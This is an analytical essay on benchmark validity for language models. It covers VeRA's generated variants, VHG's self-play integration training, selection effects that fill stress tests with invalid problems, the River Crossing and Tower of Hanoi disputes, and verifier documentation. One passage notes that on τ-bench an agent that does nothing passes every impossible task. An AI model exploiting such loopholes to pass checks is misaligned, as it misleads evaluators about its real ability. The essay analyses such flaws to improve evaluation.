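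Selecting which problems to keep can also lower the score of the model that wrote them. In *BenchEvolver*, Gemini-3.1-Pro did worse than GPT-5.5 on tasks that Gemini had written, but those tasks were selected partly based on Gemini's own failures.

Separating these effects would require an experiment in which models from several developers write problems from the same seeds, under the same selection rules, and every model attempts every problem. You could then see whether each model scores higher on its own family's problems than its general ability and the difficulty of those problems would predict. Neither experiment used this design.

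### Fresh variants as a remedy

Cheng and colleagues argue that generation reduces overfitting. If a model has relied on memorised answers, its score should fall on VeRA's equivalent variants. The average changes for the 16 models were:

| Benchmark | Seeds | Variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.2% | −14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
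| GPQA-Diamond | 79.3% | 79.4% | +0.1 |
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.3 |

All 16 models' scores fell on both AIME contests, and 14 fell further on the older one. GPQA-Diamond is a weak control because VeRA kept only variants that a strong model usually answered as expected. Beyond-AIME is a better control, although 11 of its 100 variants are just the seed problem with a new opening phrase. If that phrase made no difference, leaving those variants out would raise the average drop only from 1.0 to about 1.2 points.

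The other explanation is that a few faulty programs passed VeRA's seed check and stored wrong answers. The individual models' scores help to weigh the two explanations.

A faulty program lowers the score of every model that can solve the problem by about 3 points. On the 2025 variants, GPT-5.1 lost 0.3 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 2.3, while GLM-4.6 lost 15.7 and Minimax-M2 lost 19.7. Faulty programs would also have lowered the first two models' scores, unless those models happened to do better on the remaining variants. So the 2025 set probably had very few faults, and most of the drop must have another cause.

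The 2024 results are harder to interpret. Twelve of the 16 models lost between 11.3 and 16.7 points, although they come from several developers. You would expect such similar losses if a few programs were faulty, but also if every developer had trained on a contest that was widely available online. However, the same language model converted both contests, and it succeeded on the first try for 29 of 30 problems from 2024 and 27 of 30 from 2025. That gives no reason to expect many more faults in the 2024 set. Familiarity with the 2024 contest is still the better explanation for most of the difference between the two years, but a few faulty 2024 programs could well have contributed.

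Comparing the models' answers could often show whether an error comes from the program or the models. If several strong models give the same answer to a variant and it differs from the stored one, the program is the first thing to check. If their answers differ from the stored one and from each other, the models are more likely to be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues print two examples of wrong answers. One is to a variant of the chip problem from the earlier section, with a grid of 1 by 2 cells, four red chips and three purple chips. DeepSeek-V3.2 had solved the original 5 by 5 version but answered 5 here instead of 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it solved a 2 by 2 grid, and with only three purple chips that grid's answer would be 5. The error is hard to attribute to extra work, since the new problem is much smaller than the original.

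The other example is less convincing. Gemini 3 Pro solved the octagon problem, where you have to consider up to four corners of one colour, but failed on the 12-corner version, where the maximum is six. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that it had memorised a pattern, but it could also have made a mistake in a longer calculation. Variants with "the same logic" aren't always equally difficult, and a difference in difficulty can also cause a drop in scores.

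They also claim that the variants separate models that had scored about the same on GSM8K. The standard deviation of the 16 scores rose from 0.6 to 2.3 points, but nearly all of the increase comes from one model, Kimi-K2-thinking, which fell from 95.0 to 86.6 percent while the other 15 improved. Without that model, the standard deviation would be about 0.8. It also scored oddly on the 2024 AIME, with 15.1 percent on the hardened problems but 45.7 percent on the variants picked as the hardest. A technical fault in running the model seems a more likely cause of the drop than a weakness in grade-school arithmetic.

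Fresh variants help detect memorised answers, but they don't stop a grader from accepting wrong answers, and they may favour models related to the one that wrote them. Cheng and colleagues also suggest using the same kind of program to produce training data. A developer who trained a model on problems from one set of programs and tested it on new problems from the same set would be repeating Lample and Charton's experiment. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend using separate programs for training and testing, and keeping the test programs private.

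### Did VHG's solver learn more than its setter's habits?

VHG is a good test case because its solver was trained on generated problems and then tested on problems written by people. Two of the three tests, the Qualifier and Competition parts of AntiderivBench, come from the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. Lai and colleagues compiled the third, the Integral Stress Test, from textbooks and online sources, checked its answers by differentiation, and removed problems that also appeared among VHG's seeds.

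After three rounds of training, the solver's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, had risen by 22.0 points on the Qualifier, 22.2 on the Competition and 24.5 on the Stress Test. Lai and colleagues estimated pass@1 from 64 attempts per problem. A solver that had learned only the quirks of its setter's problems would not have improved this much on integrals from other sources.

Not all of the gain comes from the generated problems, however. Lai and colleagues also trained the same base model with ordinary reinforcement learning, without VHG's problems:

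| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | VHG, round 1 | VHG, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier | 52.5% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 74.6% |
| Competition | 28.8% | 38.8% | 45.4% | 51.0% |
| Stress Test | 43.3% | 60.2% | 64.7% | 67.8% |

Ordinary training alone raised scores by 14.0, 10.0 and 16.9 points. After three rounds, VHG scored another 8.1, 12.2 and 7.6 points higher. Some of that lead may not come from better problems, because Lai and colleagues did not give both methods the same amount of computation. The three rounds together took about 4.6 times as long as the first, and nobody knows how much ordinary training would have raised scores in the same time.

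The first round is probably a fairer comparison, although its computation wasn't matched either. Over the three tests combined, VHG led by 4.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.8. That interval accounts for the choice of test problems and the variation between attempts, but not for the variation between training runs, and each round had only one. A second run could have come out a few points higher or lower, which matters much more for a lead of 4 points than for a total gain of 22.

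In general mathematics, where the verifier is a language model, the generated problems seem to contribute even less. The solver's overall score rose from 56.8 to 69.0 percent. Ordinary training reached 67.6 percent, so it accounts for 10.8 of the 12.2 points gained.

The training and test problems may also overlap. Lai and colleagues describe removing problems shared with the seeds, but the solver trained on the setter's new problems and on an auxiliary dataset, and either could contain an integral from the Stress Test. A setter that modifies textbook functions may well reproduce a textbook exercise by accident. Such overlap is unlikely to explain gains of similar size on three tests, but searching the full training set for duplicates would take little effort.

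The gains are smaller when the solver gets several attempts at each problem. Pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct, rose only from 80.0 to 84.4 percent on the Qualifier, and did not change overall between the second and third rounds. So part of the improvement is that the solver became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which is a real gain but different from learning to solve new kinds of integrals.

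Lai and colleagues also tested the integration-trained solver in other domains:

| Test | Subject | R-Zero's gain in points | VHG's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | writing short programs | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| CRUXEval-O | predicting a program's output | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | many academic subjects | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | 0.5 | 1.4 |

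The solver's programming scores might have risen because training taught it to finish its answers properly, even if it had only memorised patterns in integrals. The base model had received no training in answering questions in a fixed format, and answers that the grader couldn't read counted as wrong. Almost any reinforcement learning might therefore have raised these scores. Lai and colleagues don't give results for ordinary training on these five tests, so it's impossible to say how much the generated integrals contributed.

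Lai and colleagues could have measured overfitting directly by testing the solver on new problems from its own setter, before and after training, and comparing that gain with the 22 to 24.5 points it gained on the human-written tests. If the solver had gained 50 points on its setter's problems, for example, more than half of that gain would not have carried over to the human-written tests.

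## Why can a stress test report failures that are not the model's?

Models fail broken problems as well as difficult ones, so a search for failures can return a set full of broken problems even if the generator rarely makes mistakes. Limits on answer length and strict rules for comparing numbers can also produce failures.

### How selection multiplies errors

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 problems, 3 percent of them invalid, and several models attempt them all. The models always fail on 95 percent of the invalid problems, mostly because the stored answers are wrong, and on 5 percent of the valid ones, because these are difficult. A stress test made up of the problems that the models always failed would contain 285 invalid problems and 485 valid ones, so 37 percent of it would be invalid.

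A verifier that passes 10 percent of invalid problems and 95 percent of valid ones would leave about 29 invalid and 461 valid problems, reducing the invalid share to 5.8 percent.

Now suppose that better models fail only 0.5 percent of the valid problems. They still fail the invalid ones, because greater ability doesn't help a model match a wrong answer.

| | Models fail 5% of valid problems | Models fail 0.5% of valid problems |
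|---|---|---|
| Invalid problems in the set | 285 | 285 |
| Valid problems in the set | 485 | about 49 |
| Invalid share without a verifier | 37% | 85% |
| Invalid share with the verifier | 5.8% | 38% |

The generator and the verifier are the same in both columns, yet the verifier that was good enough for the first set of models is no longer good enough for the second. The reason is easier to see in odds, the number of invalid problems for each valid one:

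odds in the test = odds in the pool · (invalid failed / valid failed) · (invalid accepted / valid accepted)

With the first models, this is (3/97) · (95/5) · (10/95), or about 0.06. When the models fail a tenth as many valid problems, the middle factor grows from 19 to 190. The verifier would then have to pass only 1 percent of invalid problems to get back to 5.8 percent.

The formula assumes that the verifier is as accurate on the problems models fail as on the others. A language model acting as judge is probably less accurate on those problems, because it tends to reject valid problems that it finds difficult. If the verifier passed only 60 percent of the valid problems in the first set, the invalid share would be 8.9 percent instead of 5.8 percent.

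Defects may also be less concentrated among unsolved problems in real pipelines than in the example. In Zheng and colleagues' reviews of UniCode, defects were about four times as common among problems that no model had solved as in a general sample, although the counts were small. In the example, they were twelve times as common.

The share of invalid problems also limits how high a later model can score. On the first set without a verifier, a model that solved every valid problem would score about 63 percent, and a reader who trusted the test would conclude that the model still fails more than a third of the time.

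### Six pairs and a boat with three seats

The best-known dispute over such failures concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. They compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models on four puzzles. The size of each puzzle depends on a number N, so a program can produce arbitrarily large instances. A simulator, which is a hard verifier, plays through the moves a model lists and checks that they're legal and reach the goal.

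On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero, and the paper describes this collapse as a fundamental limitation.

In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat with k seats. The boat can't cross empty, and an actor can't be on a bank with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later replication, the Apple researchers kept the boat at three seats when they raised N above 5, which made the puzzle unsolvable.

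On a safe bank, either there are no agents or every actor is with their own agent. If there are agents on both banks, each bank must therefore hold only complete actor-agent pairs.

Suppose six pairs start on the left bank. When there are first agents on both banks, the boat has just taken at most three agents across, so at least three complete pairs remain on the left. While both banks have agents, every crossing must carry complete pairs, and three seats have room for only one pair. One pair therefore comes back with the boat, which makes at least four pairs on the left, and then one pair crosses, one pair comes back, and so on. To finish, the boat must at some point take all the remaining agents off the left bank in one crossing. This is impossible because there are at least four agents on the left whenever the boat is there, and it has only three seats.

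With five pairs, the number left for that crossing can be three, and the puzzle has a solution. A four-seat boat can get any number of pairs over, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. This agrees with *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, which states that the puzzle is solvable for any number of pairs N if the boat has k ≥ 4 seats, and only for N up to 2k − 1 if the boat is smaller.

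The fault was that nobody checked whether these puzzles had solutions before admitting them to the test. The simulator's grading produced no false rejections, because every list of moves a model could submit was wrong. A model that correctly answered "this is impossible" would also have scored zero.

A computer could have found the problem in well under a second. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, counts 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements of the people and the boat for n pairs, before removing the unsafe ones. For six pairs that is 8,192, few enough for a program to search them all. The prompt in the Apple paper has a blank for the number of seats in the boat, and filling in a larger number would have fixed the instances.

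The result depends less on the impossible instances than one might expect, because the models were already failing much smaller puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. The impossible instances add scores of zero at larger sizes, but they don't explain why the scores had already reached zero at smaller ones.

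The replication tested only solvable instances and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs. But with more than five pairs, the puzzle is solvable only if the boat has at least four seats, and a boat that size makes it easy. One pair ferries the others across, one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. So the replication shows that a large number of pairs doesn't by itself make the models fail. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can search for a solution when the boat is small and there is no simple pattern to repeat.

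### The dispute over output limits

The other argument was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Every instance has a solution, and the shortest takes 2^N − 1 moves. Adding one disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer, but language models have a limit on how much text they can output.

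*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the Apple researchers had measured this limit instead of the models' ability to reason. It reports that some models stopped listing moves because the list was getting too long. It also describes a small trial in which several models wrote a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which is much shorter than a list of all 32,767 moves. The comment concludes that the results "do not support claims about fundamental reasoning limitations", and that solution length is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

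The comment had faults of its own. Its acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and an early version got the number of tokens per move wrong (a token is a word or piece of a word), as the current version admits. You can check roughly what the limit explains. At ten tokens per move, the answers would have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
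| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |

The Apple researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few to write out the solution for 13 or more disks, so failures at those sizes are not evidence about the model's ability. Solutions for 8 or 10 disks fit easily. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had models solve the puzzle in smaller steps, which makes the output limit much less of a constraint, and they still ran into trouble at around eight disks. The limit is therefore a good explanation for failures on the largest towers but a poor one for failures at the sizes where the models first began to fail.

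The comment also made a statistical argument. If a model gets each token right 99.99 percent of the time, an answer of 10,000 tokens will be free of errors only about 37 percent of the time, even if the model has learned the method perfectly. In *On Illusion of Thinking*, the computational linguist msukhareva objected that the comment gives no evidence for the 99.99 percent figure and treats errors at each step as independent, although later moves should get easier once a model has found the pattern. The objection seems right, but even if the calculation were correct, the failure would still be partly the model's. A model that has learned the method but slips halfway through has still failed to carry it out, though that isn't what people mean when they say it can't reason.

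The trial with the program has a similar weakness. Many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could reproduce one from memory. Producing such a program shows that the model has access to the method, but not that it could derive or follow the method.

Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, defended the original result and repeated msukhareva's view that the rebuttal was "weak at best". But msukhareva also called River Crossing the Apple paper's biggest weakness, so the critics and at least one defender agree about the impossible instances. They disagree about what a failure means in the Tower of Hanoi, where every puzzle is valid.

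A puzzle that takes more moves can be easier to solve. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. A simple rule gives each move in the tower, while the river puzzle requires looking ahead and sometimes bringing people back to the side they started from. The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* notes that the paper calls the number of objects in a puzzle its "complexity", though the same number can mean very different amounts of work in different puzzles. The models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the test's faults don't depend on which model takes it.

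### Problems chosen because one model fails them

In the Apple tests, a program set the difficulty. Many pipelines instead look for problems that a particular solver fails, which can distort the results even if every problem is valid.

Suppose models A and B each solve 60 percent of 1,000 valid problems, and their mistakes are independent. On a test made from the 400 problems that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 60 percent, and a test made from B's failures reverses the scores. Although the models are equally good, their ranking depends only on whose failures the developers collected.

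In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl made this argument about datasets in which people write or select examples to fool an existing model. A new model can do well on such a test by making fewer errors than the old one, or by making different errors that the test has no examples to expose. Bowman and Dahl concluded that collecting a current model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. They also worried that this practice rewards researchers for building models that are different but no better.

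Jason Phang and colleagues tested the effect in the same year, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each example and removes the examples that these classifiers predict easily. They repeated this with 18 different models as the adversary, the model whose representations are used to filter the examples.

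Stronger adversaries produced more difficult tests, as intended, but the ranking of the other models depended on which adversary was used. AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, so the comparison between models depended largely on the most doubtful labels. This is the same selection effect as in the worked example, but in data that people had written and labelled. In smaller experiments with two datasets that people had written to fool a model, the adversary's performance usually dropped the most.

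### VHG's pools of 500 problems

Lai and colleagues built challenge sets of this kind to support the claim that a small model can write problems that are hard for larger ones. For each of the three training rounds on integrals, they collected a pool of 500 distinct, verified problems that the previous round's solver, a model with 4 billion parameters, had failed to solve in all ten attempts. They then tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on the pools, each with and without its "thinking" mode, and sampled eight answers per problem.

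The hard verifier makes a large difference to how many of the reported failures come from invalid problems. Valid problems that the solver never got right made up 4.6 percent of everything the setter generated in the first round. Suppose another 25 percent was invalid and the solver failed all of it. If SymPy wrongly passed one invalid integral in a thousand, only about 0.5 percent of the never-solved problems in the pool would be invalid. If a judge passed one in ten, the share would be about 35 percent. So invalid problems probably don't explain the failures on these pools, but the same procedure with a soft verifier could easily produce a set that is one third invalid.

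Selecting problems that a solver failed ten times also distorts any comparison with that solver. Suppose the candidates were split equally between problems with pass rates of 0, 10 and 20 percent. The solver would fail all ten attempts on 35 percent of the problems with a 10 percent pass rate and on 11 percent of those with a 20 percent pass rate, so the selected problems would have an average pass rate of about 4 percent. If the same solver tried them again, it would seem to have improved from 0 to 4 percent even though it had not changed. A fair comparison with larger models therefore needs fresh attempts by the solver used for selection.

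All four models in the comparison also belong to the solver's family, Qwen3. They probably share some of its weaknesses, which would make the problems look harder for models in general than they are. A model from another developer might solve many of these problems without being any better at integration, as in the example with models A and B.

The models also had an output limit of 4,096 tokens without thinking and 32,768 with thinking. Answers cut off by the limit counted as wrong, as did answers in the wrong format. The setter's integrals got longer from round to round, so some failures in later rounds could come from the limit. Lai and colleagues note that the two modes differ in their output budgets and sampling settings as well as in thinking. Reporting how many answers were cut off would show how much the limit matters.

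Lai and colleagues also state that they did not choose the 500 problems at random, and that the pools can overlap. A low score on such a pool shows that the setter produced some valid integrals that larger models usually fail to solve. It can't show how common these integrals are in the setter's output. It also can't support the paper's further suggestion that stronger models would benefit from training on a weaker model's problems, because they trained only the small solver. A problem can be too hard for a model for reasons that make it useless for training, such as a long expression that is tedious to work through but otherwise easy.

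### Warning signs in VeRA's hardened problems

VeRA doesn't select its hardened variants by solver failures. GPT-5 writes them, and GPT-5 also checks them. That avoids selection against one solver, but it leaves open whether they are more difficult at all. These are the average scores of the 16 models that Cheng and colleagues tested:

| Seeds | Seed score | All hardened variants | Variants ranked hardest |
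|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 89.8% | 73.6% | not given |
| AIME 2024, second paper | 84.9% | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 58.8% | 54.0% |
| AMO-Bench | 31.8% | 43.0% | 38.4% |

The judge's ranking seems to track difficulty, since scores are lower on the variants it ranked hardest than on the full set of hardened variants in every row that has both. The comparison with the seeds is less encouraging, because scores fell by 16 to 17 points on the two AIME sets but hardly changed on Beyond-AIME and rose on AMO-Bench.

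Cheng and colleagues take the 17.1-point drop on hardened 2024 AIME problems as evidence that hardening works. But scores also fell by 14.2 points on the equivalent variants, which keep the logic of the seeds. The comparison is rough because the equivalent variants cover all 30 problems from 2024 and the hardened ones cover only 14. Still, most of the 17.1-point drop could come from replacing familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. The same could be true of the older AIME contests, which have been public for decades. Beyond-AIME showed little sign of familiarity in the earlier comparison, and its hardened variants were no harder than the seeds.

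On AMO-Bench, 15 of the 16 models did better on the hardened problems than on the originals, and the average score rose from 31.75 to 42.97 percent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that hardening doesn't always raise difficulty. They describe the result as feedback about which kinds of rewriting are badly calibrated, and say the judge's ability limits how difficult the problems can get. A rewrite can also make a problem easier by accident, as the redundant condition in VHG's triangle problem did.

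The seeds were probably measured differently from the variants, which may be another reason. All 16 scores on the AMO-Bench seeds are multiples of 2 points, as they would be with a single attempt at each of 50 problems. Cheng and colleagues say they used five attempts per problem, which would give steps of 0.4 points, and the scores on the 50 variants ranked hardest do come in such steps. If each step were equally likely, getting 16 multiples of 2 would be practically impossible. A single attempt makes each score noisier but shouldn't lower the average, so this doesn't explain the rise by itself. But if the number of attempts differed, other settings may have differed too.

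One of the 50 AMO-Bench seeds produced no accepted variant, but the set of hardest variants still has 50 problems. The extra problem may be one of VeRA's fallbacks, which only add an opening phrase to the seed.

Kimi-K2-thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the strangest results, because it scored higher on the problems that the judge ranked hardest. It got 15.1 percent on the 70 hardened AIME 2024 problems and 45.7 percent on the 14 ranked hardest. With five attempts per problem, that means 53 correct answers out of 350 and 32 out of 70. If the 14 problems are among the 70 and both scores come from the same run, the model would have got only 21 of the other 280 attempts right, or 7.5 percent, on supposedly easier problems.

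Its other scores are odd too. On the AIME contests from 1983 to 2001, it solved 59.6 percent of the seeds, while the other models averaged 91.8 percent, and it was the only one of the 16 to score higher on the hardened versions. Interrupted connections or answers cut off by the software could produce this pattern. A change in the problem set between runs could also produce it. The label for the hardest variants in the appendix has the suffix "1230", perhaps a date, while the label for the other 70 problems doesn't. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the pattern in the text or the appendix, so its cause is unknown.

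The averages still include these scores. Without Kimi-K2-thinking, the average drop on the hardened AIME 2024 problems would be 13.5 points instead of 17.1, so one model with unexplained results accounts for about a fifth of the difficulty that hardening seems to add.

At least one other model, Gemini 3 Pro, has results that can't come from a single run. It scored 94.0 percent on all 30 AIME problems from 2024, which means 9 wrong answers in 150 attempts. On the 14 of those problems used as seeds for the hardened set, it scored 75.7 percent, or 17 wrong answers in 70 attempts. A subset can't contain more errors than the whole, so the seed score must come from a separate, much worse run. That low score also makes hardening appear to have little effect on this model, because its score fell by only 1.1 points from there. Starting from 94 percent, the drop would have been about 19 points.

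Rounding may have caused some failures as well. AIME answers are whole numbers, but a hardened variant can have a decimal answer, and VeRA accepts an answer only if it is within 0.001 of the stored one. For the triangle variant that the judge ranked hardest, with R = 38, r = 10 and an angle of 75°, the printed answer is 2755.94, while the exact value begins 2755.94104. If the tolerance is an absolute difference, these are just too far apart to match. A correct solver would then fail if it rounded to two decimal places and the program stores the exact value, or if it gave more digits and the program stores the rounded one. The full question may say how to round, but this would need to be checked.

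### Tests with a proven answer

One way to rule out broken problems is to build each one around a proof of its answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) does this to test programs called verifiers. A verifier receives a neural network that sorts inputs into classes and tries to prove that no small change to a given input can change its class. If no such change exists, the network is robust at that input.

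Earlier tests had no independent source of correct answers. According to Troxell and colleagues, the annual competition for these programs settles some disagreements by majority vote. If no program finds a change to the input that alters the network's classification, the competition counts the network as robust. If most of the programs made the same mistake, it would become the official answer, as in R-Zero's votes.

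Troxell and colleagues build the network around a mathematical fact. One of their constructions uses pairs of quantities that can't both be negative. A simple pair is x + 1 and −x + 1, with x between −2 and 2. Each can be as low as −1, but they always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. A network that bases its decision on the larger one is robust, and the proof takes one line.

A program that analyzes the two quantities separately misses this. It finds that each can be negative but can't rule out that both are negative at once, so it has to split the range of x into smaller parts and check each one. This takes a long time when there are many pairs and many input dimensions. The program PyRAT solved all 14 instances of this type, in 21 seconds on average, whereas Marabou solved 2 within the limit of ten minutes per instance. Marabou's failures can't be due to a wrong reference answer,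 because the proof doesn't depend on any program having solved the instance. The same would hold for an instance that every program failed, which is where a majority vote is least useful.

Another construction puts a layer at the front of the network that computes

t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β)

For any x between α and β, both maximums are zero and the result is t. The rest of the network, however large and complicated, therefore always receives the same input. The four programs that could read these networks solved all five in about four to six seconds on average, so this construction makes the answer certain without necessarily making the problem difficult.

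The fifth program is listed as scoring 0 out of 5. Troxell and colleagues explain that it did not support that kind of network, so even in this test a zero can mean a lack of support rather than a failed attempt.

The known answers did expose real errors. All 225 instances in the main test are robust, yet several programs reported that some weren't. Many of these false reports came mainly from limited numerical precision. For example, Troxell and colleagues computed exactly how large a change a network could withstand and then asked about changes up to 99.9 percent of that size. The label also depends on a numerical calculation, and this close to the boundary, the precision of that calculation matters as much as the precision of the programs under test.

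All 225 instances have the same correct answer, so a program that always output "robust" would get a perfect score. Wrongly reporting that a network is robust is also more dangerous than the opposite mistake, because somebody might rely on a network that isn't safe. Troxell and colleagues ran a separate test with networks they knew were not robust, which revealed a bug that made one popular program report some of them as robust. The program's developers have since fixed it.

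## What should the documentation of a verifier say?

The boat in the River Crossing puzzles had too few seats, and VeRA's grader may have marked correct answers wrong because of a rounding rule. Finding either fault took a close reading or a recalculation, although the people who built the tests could have stated the relevant fact in one line. A verifier record would be a short document, published with the problems, that collects such facts. Lai and colleagues call for explicit documentation but don't list what it should contain. The list could start from the failures a reader would want to detect.

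### Working back from the failures

τ-bench tests agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools, on customer service for an airline. Some of its tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should refuse, so the verifier checks that the booking database is the same at the end as at the start. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that does nothing at all passes every one of these tasks. They make up 38 percent of the airline set, on which an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent.

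The record should therefore begin with what the verifier checks and the assumption behind that check. In this case, the verifier checks that the database is unchanged, and the assumption is that the agent left it unchanged because it had read the ticket rules. Anyone who had to write down that assumption would have had a good chance of realizing that an agent that does nothing would also pass.

The record should also include conventions on wording and answer format. Drawing on experience with Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents, Bercovich (2026) suggests in *Good Benchmarks* imagining two experts who each write a verifier from the problem text alone. If the text is clear, any answer that passes one verifier should also pass the other. For VeRA's triangle, one expert might store 600 and the other 375. When a task's author replies that a convention is standard in the field, Bercovich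 wants an authoritative source for it, and the record is a good place to cite one. But the solver sees only the problem, so any convention that affects the answer has to appear there too.

The documentation should give the version of every tool, because tools change after a test comes out. In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, 13 of the 46 problems for the Chrome browser broke because websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome problems by 28 percentage points. The documentation should also give the limits on time, memory and output. Time limits matter even for a hard verifier, because if SymPy has ten seconds to simplify an expression, the same answer can pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. Bercovich would run a verifier hundreds of times and expect no failures. If 300 runs on a correct answer all succeed, the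 failure rate is probably below 1 percent.

A verifier's error rates are only useful with a description of the sample they were measured on. KernelBench grades programs for graphics processors by running them on random numbers, but always with the same array shapes and memory layouts. According to Zhu and colleagues, this overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Someone who measured the verifier's errors on those same shapes would have found nothing wrong. The documentation should include where the sample came from, who decided which verdicts were right, and counts as well as percentages.

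Rejection counts may look like bookkeeping, but you can't interpret a judge's error rates without them. Take the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 95 percent of valid problems and 30 percent of invalid ones, and apply it to two different pools:

| Share of the pool accepted | Valid share of the pool | Invalid among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 9% |
| 40% | 15% | 63% |

The label "accepted by a judge with 95 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity" would be true of both sets, but most of the problems in the second set are broken.

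The record should also name the models that wrote, solved and judged the problems, since related models can make the same mistake. It should state the rule used to select problems for difficulty, because selecting hard problems raises the share of defective ones. Finally, it should list each change with its date and its effect on scores. Bercovich notes that fixing a bug in a task sometimes turns it from very hard to very easy, which is a reason to ask what had made it hard.

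### Filling in the record for VHG

This is how far the paper by Lai and colleagues fills in such a record for the two kinds of problem:

| Entry | Integrals | General mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier checks | Both expressions are well formed, and the derivative of the stored answer equals the integrand | Fixed filters, then five true-or-false questions to a language model |
| What it assumes | Not given | Not listed, but the paper warns that the judge can miss subtle errors and missing information |
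| Conventions | One boxed formula with multiplication signs written out; range of x and permitted functions not given | One boxed answer that covers everything asked; no problems whose answer is "no solution" |
| Tools and versions | SymPy, version not given | DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, settings not given |
| Limits | Verifier's time limit not given | Setter's solution under 300 words; judge's output limit not given |
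| Measured error rates | Not given | Not given |
| Models in each role | Qwen3-4B-Base writes and solves; a DeepSeek chat model supplied the first examples | The same, with DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 as judges |
| Selection for difficulty | Pass rate from 0.1 to 0.9 for training; no success in ten attempts for the challenge pools | Pass rate from 0.1 to 0.9 for training |
| Rejections | 24.5 percent at the end of the first round, reasons not given | A chart of accepted shares, estimated from samples |
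| Changes since release | Not given | Not given |

Lai and colleagues have released their code, which may well contain the SymPy version and the time limit. But a reader who only wants to interpret a score shouldn't have to search the code for these details, and the error rate won't be there because nobody measured it.

One of the printed problems gives a clue about the missing range of x. The setter started from −1/x and produced the integrand

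(sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x²

The answer is −sin(ln|x|)/x. You can check it by differentiating, since the derivative of ln|x| is 1/x for real x other than zero. But SymPy treats x as a complex number by default, and |x| then has no ordinary derivative. So the verifier probably declared x to be real, declared it positive (which makes the bars redundant), or compared the two sides at a few real numbers, and one line in the record would be enough to state which. The choice also affects whether x²/2 passes as the integral of √(x²).

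The documentation should also say which functions an answer may use. Textbooks often say that e^(−x²) can't be integrated, meaning that no combination of the usual "elementary" functions has it as a derivative. SymPy also includes the error function, erf, and the derivative of (√π/2)·erf(x) is exactly e^(−x²). A setter could store (√π/2)·erf(x) as the reference answer, and the check would rightly accept it. A solver that replied "no elementary antiderivative exists" would also be right, but the check would reject its answer.

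The column for general mathematics looks fuller because the paper prints the judge's whole prompt. But its missing error rate is a much more serious gap than the one for integrals, because the share of invalid problems could be 2 percent or 20. Lai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 label 100 of the general problems to see how varied they were, and they state that no human annotator independently validated those labels. A similar statement about the judge's verdicts would have been more useful.

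### What VeRA's release list leaves out

Cheng and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a VeRA benchmark release four things:

1. the template, generator and verifier for each seed
2. the rule that turns identifiers into random numbers
3. acceptance rates and common kinds of failure
4. the identifiers of the problems used in each reported test

With the items on this list, another researcher can rebuild every problem and its stored answer exactly. Few benchmarks make that possible, and the list covers tools and rejections better than VHG's paper does. But an exact rebuild also reproduces any mistakes. The triangle program would return 600 again, and a reader could not tell from the list that the program had assumed one reading of the angle.

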